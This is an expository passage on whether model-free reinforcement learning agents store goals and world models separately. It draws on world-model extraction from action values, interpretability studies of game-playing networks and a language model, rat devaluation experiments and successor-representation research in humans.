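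Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The researchers trained agents to bring its fingertip to one of four points, each at a distance of 1 from the centre, and rewarded them only on arrival. The learned action values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had a normalised error of 0.00012. The model was accurate about the joints' speeds as well as their positions, although no reward depended directly on speed.

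They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals that the original agent had never had: a point twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulator. The agent's values therefore contained enough information to solve tasks that the agent itself could not receive as goals.

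In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One agent learned to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, by mean squared error. Letcher and colleagues hypothesize that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode accurate dynamics for all the variables that those depend on.

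### How much of the accuracy comes from the extraction

Such inaccurate values can still yield a good model partly because errors in values accumulate over the whole future, while P-learning compares values only one step apart. If every action value is too high by 1 and γ is 0.99, the two sides of each Bellman equation differ by only 0.01, because nearly the same excess appears on both sides. P-learning depends on how values change from one state to the next, which a network can get right even when their overall level is wrong.

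The extraction also relies on much information that doesn't come from the agent. In Reacher and MountainCar, the experimenters supply the variables that make up a state and the exact formula for the reward. They also know that the dynamics are deterministic, which excludes every alternative like the 90% jump in the corridor. A neural network that represents P also tends to learn smooth dynamics, which these environments have. The extraction might also help explain the MountainCar result. If two agents with different goals yield models with nearly the same errors, those errors must come from something the agents share, which might be the way they learned or the procedure that extracted the models. Running P-learning on exact values would help distinguish these possibilities, because any remaining error would come from the procedure.

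However, the extraction method can't account for all of the extracted models' accuracy. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents with networks of many widths and depths, keeping the other settings the same. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.99 to −0.95. If the accuracy came mainly from P-learning, weak agents should have yielded models about as good as those of strong ones. Agents with higher returns also yielded models in which new policies did better on unseen goals, with a correlation of 0.95. This comparison across agents is a much better control than most work on hidden structure in networks offers. Flexible alignment maps, by contrast, fitted algorithms to untrained networks. The correlations don't show that the agents performed well *because* of the model, since more accurate values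 would improve both the return and the extraction.

### The reward has to come from outside

P-learning takes the reward function as an input. In the two-button example, the agents in the top left and the bottom right have the same values, 1 for a and 0 for b. An experimenter who knows that the agent was rewarded for X can conclude from these values that a leads to X, while one who knows that it was rewarded for Y can conclude that a leads to Y. An experimenter who doesn't know the reward can't conclude either. The theorems therefore don't resolve the ambiguity between goal and world, but they show that knowing one is often enough to find the other.

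The same holds in the corridor with the locked door. If the experimenter knows that the prize is worth 1, they can infer the lock from the table, because a value of 0 for moving right from cell 3 means that the move doesn't reach cell 4. If the prize is worth 0, they can't infer the lock, because that value is 0 whether or not the door is locked.

A wrong assumption about the reward may not produce an obviously bad fit. In the earlier example, the agent learned to find its reward in the bottom cell. An experimenter who wrongly believes the reward was at the top would assign a value of 1 to arriving at the top and 0 to arriving at the bottom, and leave the values of the three cells between unchanged. Moving down from cell 3 has a value of 1 in the agent's table, so the experimenter would conclude that it leads to the top. Moving up from cell 1 has a value of 0, so it would appear to lead to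 the bottom. The fit is perfect because the table is consistent both with an agent that wants the bottom and has a correct map, and with one that wants the top and has a map with the two ends exchanged.

If the reward may depend on the action as well as the outcome, there is no limit to this. For any transition function P′ whatever, one can define

r′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P′(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

and the agent's values are then exactly right for the world P′ with the reward r′. Adding goals doesn't help, because the experimenter can define a new reward for each.

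Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the opposite problem, inferring the reward from an agent's policy and the transition function. Richens and colleagues describe planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own method as three ways of inferring one of environment, goal and policy from the other two. The data requirements are also symmetric, since fully determining a reward takes the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments, and determining an environment takes its behaviour under several goals. None of these methods infers two of the three items at once, which is much the same point Dennett made about beliefs and desires.

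An engineer usually knows the reward, because somebody wrote it down for training. It is also the right reward to use for a network that outputs action values, since those values are estimates of it. The betting method instead assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives. Both assumptions are reasonable when the experimenter controls the system's training, but much less so when the system's origin is unknown.

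### Recoverable information and separate parts

These results weaken the claim that a model-free agent has only habits. A table of values for enough goals determines the transition function, and even the plain corridor table does so if the experimenter knows its reward and that the environment is deterministic. P-learning never interacts with the environment, so anyone who denies that such an agent knows anything about the world has to explain where the information came from.

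But the theorems don't establish that the world model is part of the agent. The experimenter separates reward from dynamics by solving equations that the agent may never solve. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The Reacher agent, for example, had enough information to reach a target speed, but turning that information into behaviour took an extraction procedure and a new round of training.

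Trying to meet the disjointness requirement this way would run into the same difficulty. An experimenter could extract P from one agent, combine it with the reward of another, solve the Bellman equation and overwrite the second agent's entire table with the result. The new table would produce the right behavior, but the experimenter would have done all the planning outside the agent, much as an unrestricted alignment map itself carries out the algorithm it is supposed to find.

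Goal-conditioned agents come closer to keeping their goals separate from their knowledge of the world, because what they store about the dynamics has to serve every goal. Letcher and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Huang and Russell on environments whose transition function needs an exponentially smaller circuit than Q⋆ does. In such an environment, a network with limited capacity could do better by representing the dynamics and computing values from them. The theorems don't guarantee that training will find this solution.

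## What has been found inside networks trained without a world model

Whether training produces separate parts for the goal and the world is an empirical question, and researchers have now looked inside several networks that were never trained to predict the next state. Most of these networks are actors, which output preferences between actions. One is a critic, and none is a Q-network that acts on its own action values. The findings are therefore only indirect evidence about such Q-networks, but they are good evidence of what model-free training can produce inside a network.

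### Weights and activations

A network's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. If the goal changes from one input to the next, as it does for the agent that reads a goal sign in the corridor, the activations must represent it, though the weights alone can store a goal that never changes. The activations must also represent knowledge of the world that varies, such as the position of the walls in the current level. The weights can store the rule that pressing "right" moves the agent one square to the right, because it holds in every level.

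Interchange interventions act only on activations, so they can't find a goal that lives only in the weights.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 250 million steps of the game. The network's design, called DRC, has three recurrent layers of 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move.

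The researchers looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for that square and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Across a whole level, their predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still refining them.

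To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vectors to the activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route with the correct direction. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With vectors of similar size from random probes, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which a route has a problem and then changes.

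Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its routes. They could read many of its channels directly, without probes, and labelled 59 of the 96 as path channels. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right or, in the channels that track the agent, that the agent will. The researchers then erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the size of the groups.

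Taufeeque and colleagues also took 10,000 transitions from the network's play and edited the activations to make it choose a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing a small group of channels that carry only the next move worked 99.7% of the time. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, probably because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Interventions based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes partly relied on channels that correlate with the plan but have no causal effect.

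Suppose a box stands in column 2 of an open row and the target is in column 5. The network first activates the "right" channel at column 2 and at column 4, since a push from column 4 would put a box on the target. A kernel, a small block of weights that the network applies at every square, then copies the activation at column 2 one square to the right. Another kernel copies the activation at column 4 one square to the left, and the two chains meet at column 3. Further kernels allow a route to turn a corner. If a route reaches a dead end, the walls contribute negative numbers, which the same kernels pass back along the route until it disappears. If two routes survive, the channels for different directions suppress each other and only the stronger route remains.

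The one-square shift matches what happens to a box when the agent pushes it. The weights therefore contain a piece of the transition function, and the network uses it at every decision, which is more than P-learning can establish. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar kernels. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 let the original network, trained on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 level.

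### Looking for a goal in Sokoban

Neither study found a goal variable in the full sense. The nearest candidates are eight "entity" channels, most of which mark where the targets are, but those positions are facts about the level, not the goal. The goal of getting boxes onto targets never changes in Sokoban, so the activations don't need to carry it. It seems to lie in the weights that start a chain at every target. Neither study reports a setting that would make the network aim for something else, such as pushing every box into a corner. The erasure test doesn't help either, because the network can read the targets from the board again at every step.

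Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the path channels look a lot like action values. They hold a number for each square and direction, targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the largest. But the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so true action values would fall with distance from the target, and these activations don't. The network tends to take short routes only because the two ends of a short chain meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

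So this network combines goals with knowledge of the world, but it does so anew for each level, using information that it first represents separately. A test for disjoint parts might find separate representations of target positions and walls early in the computation, but it probably wouldn't find them if restricted to the path channels.

### Where the cheese is

The search for goals inside trained agents goes back to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based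 on three distances, including the distance from the fork between the two paths to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels visibly tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%, so the channels carry mostly, though not only, the cheese's location. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese was more effective at drawing the agent, which means other parts of the network also carry its location.

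A commenter called CatGoddess asked why a channel that follows the cheese should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it could just as well encode a belief about where the cheese is. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that first reported the work, contains evidence that mostly supports the belief interpretation. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the agent ignore the cheese most of the time, and the agent often but not always behaved exactly as it would in a maze with no cheese. Adding the vector had little effect. The vector also worked in a second maze if the cheese there was in roughly the same place, but a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on the cheese's location.

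One of the researchers replied that any motivation must come down to ordinary computations, and that the term here means a circuit that pulls the agent towards a marked spot. That seems fair, but by that definition the motivation is in the circuit's weights, and the channel only supplies the spot's location.

Later in the same network, the separation disappears. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer effectively represent a direction to move. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right region, and often to the corner when it isn't. By this layer, the network has combined the walls, the cheese and its tendency to go to the corner into one recommendation, much as a table of action values would.

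### Several targets in the same channels

When an agent has only one kind of target, it is hard to tell whether its network has a dedicated representation of its current target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a follow-up in a game called Heist, where the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The study placed each of the four items in turn at the end of the same passage and recorded the network's activations along the way. No channels in the later layers specialised in one item. The same channels responded to all four, at different levels but with almost identical rises and falls over time (average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers).

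Adding a single constant to every activation in a layer changed which item the agent went for, though it could still find its way around. In an open maze with one item in each of four arms, the agent normally went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time.

The agent might meet the disjointness requirement, even though the target and the layout appear entangled when whole channels are assigned to variables. The requirement allows a change of coordinates, so the average level of a layer can serve as one coordinate and the differences between squares as the others. However, the offsets push the network into unusual states, and the study could find the right values only by trial.

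A deeper problem is that the offset may not change a goal. The network marks places it still has to visit with strongly negative activations, which fade as it collects the items. Raising every activation therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. An agent that wrongly believed it was at that stage would make the same moves as one that had come to prefer green keys, so the moves are ambiguous in the same way as in the much smaller two-button table.

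The markings themselves guide the agent. Setting them to zero in three of the four arms made the agent go to the remaining arm every time. When the items were shuffled, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained.

### Changing the goal through the weights

An experimenter trained a transformer of about 5 million parameters on a billion steps of Craftax, a game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, then used linear probes to look for the agent's current goal. The probes predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with very accurately, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. If the agent has no wood and is standing beside a tree, anyone looking at the screen can guess what it will do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also failed to redirect the agent. This is evidence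 against a linear code for those particular goals, but the network may encode them nonlinearly or encode other goals.

The experimenter had more success with the weights. Copies of the agent were trained for 50 million more steps, each rewarded for one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and penalized for changes to its weights. The experimenter then grafted only the weights that had changed most in a copy into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make the original do as well as the copy on the new reward. Training on the same reward from different random seeds changed many of the same weights, and similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, shared more of the changed weights than dissimilar tasks did. With two grafts at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

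This looks like a set of goals stored in fairly separate places in the weights. The experimenter interprets it more cautiously, as a collection of reflexes that one can strengthen or weaken, with no general place for an arbitrary goal. Nearly all the new rewards were for things the agent already did in normal play. The penalty on changes also favours small edits, so the method may account for some of the apparent separation.

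The experiment did not include a comparison with a changed world. The experimenter could have kept the reward and altered a rule, for instance by making iron require a different tool, and then checked which weights changed. If largely the same weights changed in both cases, the network would store its goal and its knowledge together, as the two-button table does. If different weights changed, that would be the best evidence so far that a model-free agent has separate parts for each.

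A smaller experiment suggests that some knowledge survives a change of goal. An agent with networks 128 units wide learned to pick up a purple key in a 4×4 grid, then a blue one, then a purple one again, switching after every 15 rounds of practice. At first it needed more than 15 rounds to do well at either task. Later, it recovered to an average return of about 0.9 to 0.95, out of roughly 1, by the end of most 15-round phases. Skills that serve both goals, such as reaching a key without hitting the moving obstacle, presumably stayed in place. These results describe the agent's behaviour and don't show which weights changed.

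### What a critic's values show

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined a critic directly. Their agent played Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax, and had been trained for 10 billion steps with a standard actor-critic method. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

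The researchers edited one feature of a state at a time and recorded how the critic's value changed. They compared the results with the ranking of states that someone who knows the rules would predict. For example, a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, so a state with both should have a higher value than one that lacks either.

| Test | States or episodes | Expected ordering held |
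|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, against the three other combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, against the three other combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant, against an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Late inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late state | 10,000 | 89.1% |

A random ranking would pass the first two tests a quarter of the time and the third half the time. The last row concerns a shortcut for estimating the remaining reward. Each achievement is rewarded only once per episode and the network has no memory, so a full inventory is a good sign that little reward remains. The critic also tended to value nearby water more when the agent was thirsty and in poor health, and the expected ordering held in 82.25% of states.

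Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, but the orderings don't establish that, because any accurate value function would satisfy most of them. If the agent is about to collect a diamond, the state is worth nearly 1 more than it would be without the diamond. A critic can learn this from the rewards that followed similar states, without representing what the next state will look like. The critic also estimates the values of states, not actions, and state values alone can't show which button collects the diamond.

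The ordering isn't even enough to show that the critic combines the diamond with the pickaxe. A critic that added 0.2 for any visible diamond and 0.3 for any iron pickaxe would value the four combinations at 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It would pass the ordering test every time without having learned that the diamond and the pickaxe are useless without each other. The inventory effect makes this kind of addition unlikely, because extra items usually lower the critic's values. A better test would measure whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is visible than when it isn't.

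A critic's values can also make it look as if it hasn't learned a rule when it has. The critic usually gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, although collecting stone requires one. It may still have learned that requirement. The lower value could arise because stone is everywhere and a missing pickaxe suggests that the reward for making one is still to come.

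The choice of states limits the results as well. In the first three tests, the agent was just about to collect the item, so they show nothing about planning for a distant diamond. The researchers also replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can mine too.

Above all, the critic doesn't choose the actions; the actor does. The two seem to agree. The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, and the critic's value was negative in 71.84% of the states just before this, so by its estimate ending the episode was worth more than continuing. Such agreement is expected, since the critic's estimates trained the actor. But the actor may not have learned everything the critic has. To find out, the researchers would have to apply their edits to the actor's input and see, for instance, whether it stops heading for a distant diamond when the pickaxe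 disappears.

### A language model that reads its goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had already learned from large amounts of text and was given no training on the grid itself. The prompt contains the whole grid and an instruction to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The model therefore receives its goal as an input, and its behavior in the grid doesn't come from rewards earned there.

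The study decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe identified the contents of 75.7% of cells and a linear probe 39.1%. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that in many of these cases the model had the right goal but an inaccurate representation of the grid. However, the non-linear probe may compute part of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations, for much the same reason that flexible alignment maps are unreliable.

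Another probe decoded the model's upcoming moves. Its accuracy for the next move was 41.5% before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.49% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map became harder to decode after the reasoning, perhaps because the model no longer used it after choosing a move. These results don't show that the model uses the map to choose its moves, and overwriting activations in any single layer never changed its action.

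The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it has a goal from the prompt in its activations and a competing attraction to keys in its weights, much as the maze agent was drawn to both the cheese and the corner.

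### Where the parts separate

| Agent | Found in the activations | Apparently in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Target positions and planned routes | The aim of putting boxes on targets, and the effect of a push |
| Maze | Position of the cheese, in 11 channels and elsewhere | The pull of the cheese and of the corner |
| Heist | Current target or stage of the game, in shared channels | The preferred order of the items |
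| Craftax | No goal beyond what the screen shows | Small sets of weights that redirect the agent |
| Language model | Rough positions of agent and goal | Attraction to keys |

The clearest separation is in the activations, between things that vary from level to level and that the input already shows separately, such as targets and walls. The architecture also helps. Each channel in the Sokoban and maze networks is a map of the level, so information about a square tends to stay at that square. Transformers have no built-in map, and the evidence for separate parts is weaker in both of the transformers here. Some of the separation that researchers have found may therefore come from the input and the architecture, and have little to do with agency.

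None of these studies ran the mixed swap that the disjointness requirement calls for, which takes the goal from one input and the world from another. The maze experiment came closest. It transferred the position of the cheese into a maze with different walls, but measured only whether the agent's action changed, not how often the new action matched a planner's choice. The full test could be tried on the Sokoban network by combining the target positions from one level with the walls from another and checking whether the network produces a correct route for the combination. Even a perfect score would show only that the network represents the target positions separately from its map. The goal of putting boxes on those targets would still be in the weights, which swapping activations does not change.

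## What happens when the goal or the world changes

Even when a goal is stored in an agent's weights, an experimenter can test for it by making an outcome worthless, or changing what leads to it, and watching whether the agent's behaviour adjusts before it has had new practice. Psychologists have run these revaluation tests on rats since about 1980 to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. The four positions disagree most clearly about these tests. A planner that stores its reward and its world model separately should adjust at once, while an agent that uses a table of action values should carry on as before. The dispute is over whether the second agent has failed a test of agency or only a test of flexibility.

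### Belief and desire in rats

In *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) repeat a requirement from an earlier paper of theirs that nobody should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that the action depends on both. The belief must be about what the action causes, and the desire must be for that outcome at its current value. These conditions leave open how the animal stores the belief and the desire. Simple learned associations between actions and outcomes might be enough, as de Wit and Dickinson argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (2009).

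Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the animal's desire for its outcome. In the first report of the effect, by Adams and Dickinson in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then put them off the pellets by letting them eat some and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Control rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats got the lever back, it delivered no pellets, and those with the aversion pressed it less than the controls did (recounted in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, 2005).

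The lever had to be empty because, if pressing had still produced pellets, a rat with only action values would also have stopped after a few bad experiences. With an empty lever, the extra drop in pressing must come from the rat combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

In one pair of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats earned 50 pellets at one per press and 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses, and the aversion reduced their pressing. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reviews these and later experiments, in which Adams, Dickinson and a colleague varied the training:

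| Training before devaluation | Pressed less than controls? |
|---|---|
| 100 pellets, one for every press | Yes |
| 500 pellets, one for every press | No |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, within 2 days | Yes |
| The same, spread over 10 days | No |
| 100 pellets for about 550 presses | Yes |
| The same, plus hundreds of free pellets beforehand | No |
| Two sessions of 30 pellets, with more pellets for faster pressing | Yes |
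| Two sessions of 30 pellets, with timing set mainly by the clock | No |

The rats that had earned 500 pellets did dislike them. Once the lever delivered pellets again, they pressed less than their controls. Their dislike had not affected their pressing until pressing brought them a pellet.

Long practice doesn't always have this effect. Nelson cites experiments by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats learned several actions for several rewards, and devaluation still reduced a heavily practised action. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules where faster pressing earns more, in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*. The rats' goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. So repetition alone does not predict which actions become habits.

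Contingency degradation tests the belief by weakening or reversing the connection between action and outcome. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets until they had earned either 120 or 360 on each. Both levers still delivered pellets after that, but the experimenters also gave the rats a sucrose solution about every 30 seconds, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less than the other, while the rats with more training showed no such difference.

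Heyes and Dickinson report a stranger case, in which a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at it. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon stopped pecking because the signal no longer predicted anything. Once it stopped, the food returned, the signal became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. A Q-learner in the pigeon's place would learn to stop pecking and would not resume, because not pecking would earn food and come to have a higher value than pecking. Action values therefore do change with an action's consequences, but only through repeated experience.

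### Are habits stored values?

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that a rat's habits are model-free values. In their theory, as Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues describe it in *Predictive representations* (2024), the brain has a model-based controller in the prefrontal cortex, which plans, and a model-free one in the dorsolateral striatum, which stores values. For each action, the brain relies on whichever controller gives the more certain estimate. Early in training, the stored values rest on little experience, so planning is more reliable. After hundreds of pellets, the stored values have settled while planning is still noisy, so the brain relies on the stored values. A rat that then keeps pressing for a disgusting pellet is acting on values that are out of date, as a corridor agent does when its prize has lost its worth but its table hasn't changed.

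Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig objected in 2019 that habits need no values at all. On their view, an action becomes a habit because the animal has often taken it in a given situation, whether or not it paid. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, build simulated people on this idea. Each candidate action a has a habit strength H(a) and a separately calculated goal-directed value Q(a), and the simulated person takes the action with the highest

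U(a) = w · Q(a) + (1 − w) · H(a).

Stress, exhaustion or mental load lowers w, the weight given to an action's value relative to its habit strength. Suppose that in a power cut, flicking the light switch has a habit strength of 0.9 and a value of 0, while lighting a candle has a habit strength of 0 and a value of 1. When w is 0.5, the candle scores 0.5 and the switch scores 0.45, so the person lights the candle. When w falls to 0.4, the candle scores 0.4 and the switch scores 0.54, so the person flicks the switch even though the power is out.

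Neither theory fully explains the rat experiments. If repetition alone made habits, the free pellets should have made no difference, because the two groups had pressed the lever equally often. But the pellets shouldn't affect a plain Q-learner either, because the rats received them while the lever was out of reach, so there was no press to credit with the reward. The dispute affects what we can infer about networks from rats. If habits come from repetition alone, a rat's habit doesn't reflect what the rat wanted, so it is a poor analogy for a table of action values, where each entry was learned from reward.

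### Three learners in the corridor

An agent can also store something between a full model and finished values. The successor representation is M, the discounted number of visits to each state x that the agent can expect:

M(s, a, x) = E[ 1(s₁ = x) + γ · 1(s₂ = x) + γ² · 1(s₃ = x) + … ],

where the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Multiplying each M(s, a, x) by r(x) and adding up gives the action value. A plain Q-learner keeps only the total. A successor learner stores M and r separately and multiplies them when it has to choose. It needs no transition function to learn M. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, M obeys a Bellman equation of its own, so an agent can learn it with a temporal-difference rule in which visits take the place of rewards. In action form, with a′ as the agent's next action, the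 rule is

M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α · [ 1(s′ = x) + γ M(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x) ].

In the five-cell corridor, moving right from cell 1 gives expected visits of 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 4 and 0.729 for cell 5. The only prize is in cell 5, so the value is 0.729 × 1, the same as in the plain table.

Now an experimenter changes the corridor and shows each learner the change without letting it start from the left. If the prize has become worthless, the experimenter moves the learner from cell 4 into cell 5 until it has learned that arriving there pays nothing. If there is a locked door between cells 3 and 4, the experimenter has the learner push at it from cell 3 until it has learned all it can there. Then the experimenter puts the learner back in cell 1. It gives moving right these values:

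| Learner | What it stores | Prize worthless | Door locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q | Q | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Successor representation | M and r | 0 | 0.729 |
| Model-based | P and r | 0 | 0 |
| Correct value | | 0 | 0 |

The plain Q-learner has changed only the entry for the move it practised, so after the prize loses its worth, it still walks from cell 1 to cell 4. There, moving right is now worth 0 but moving left is still worth 0.81, so it shuttles between cells 3 and 4 while the old values fall. The successor learner has set r to 0 for cell 5, and that one correction lowers every value. But when someone locks the door, its record of where it can expect to get from cell 1 is out of date, and it multiplies an outdated 0.729 by a correct 1. Only the model-based learner gets both changes right, by solving the Bellman equation again. It too had to be at the door to discover the lock, and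 without that discovery it would still walk right, as the Q-learner would.

*Reward Bases* notes that, because V = Mr in matrix form, a successor learner that has stored M can recompute its values immediately after any change in r. However, these are values for the old policy, which may no longer be the best one. Suppose the prize moves from cell 5 to cell 1, and the learner learns the new rewards in both cells. Its M for moving left from cell 3 is still based on the old policy of turning right again at cell 2. The expected number of visits to cell 1 is therefore 0, and the new prize adds nothing to the value of going left. The successor learner stores its reward separately from its predictions, but its old goal still affects the predictions, as it did for the predictor in Tang and colleagues' design.

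An agent can pass a devaluation test with even less than this. For a fixed policy, the action values for separate rewards can be added together, so an agent could keep one table of action values for food and another for water, and weight each by its current need. It would stop valuing food as soon as it was full, without storing any transitions or expected state visits. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes the related point that temporal-difference learning can produce choices that look model-based if it works on a successor representation. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence that an agent stores an outcome's worth separately from something else it has learned, but not that it has a step-by-step model of the world.

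### What people do

Most of the early animal experiments changed only the value of an outcome, so their results couldn't be used to distinguish a planner from a successor learner. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues separated the two in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017) by also changing the transitions. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. They watched two sequences of three pictures, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one, and said which starting picture they preferred. Then they watched only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In some games, the two final rewards had been swapped. In others, the rewards stayed with their pictures, but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. In both cases, the worse starting picture had become the better one, and participants had to work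 this out without seeing the starting pictures again.

A planner would adjust to a change in either rewards or transitions, while a plain Q-learner would adjust to neither. People adjusted to both, but more when the rewards had changed (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). After a change in transitions, their preferences still shifted far more than in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). They also took longer to answer after a change in transitions, which fits the idea that some of them were working out the consequences again.

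One possible explanation is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues had 88 people choose their way through the rooms of a castle and added a third kind of change, in which a large reward appeared in a room that had not been worth choosing before. Only a reward had changed, so a planner that learns quickly about rewards should have adapted, but a successor learner should not have, for the same reason that the corridor learner ignores a prize in cell 1. In a logistic regression, the odds that someone switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after the ordinary reward change as after the transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as after the new kind. The odds after the new kind and after the transition change did not differ significantly.

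A mixture of planning and successor representation fitted these results, while neither did alone. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates another possible mixture, in which the brain may replay past experience during a pause and update its stored values before the next choice. Replay would also help a plain Q-learner. If it remembers individual steps of earlier walks, it can replay the step from cell 3 to cell 4 after learning that cell 5 is empty, and so lower the value for cell 3 without walking there again. The remembered steps then supply much of the information that a transition function would, even though the agent never plans when it chooses.

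Later work has continued to test the rival explanations. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task and compared them with simulated learners, including a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

In every condition of these experiments, some people failed to adjust. This is the plainest fact that bears on the dispute about separate parts, because these people had been collecting rewards successfully a minute earlier, and nobody would conclude from their failure that they had no goal.

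### Networks that keep an earlier goal

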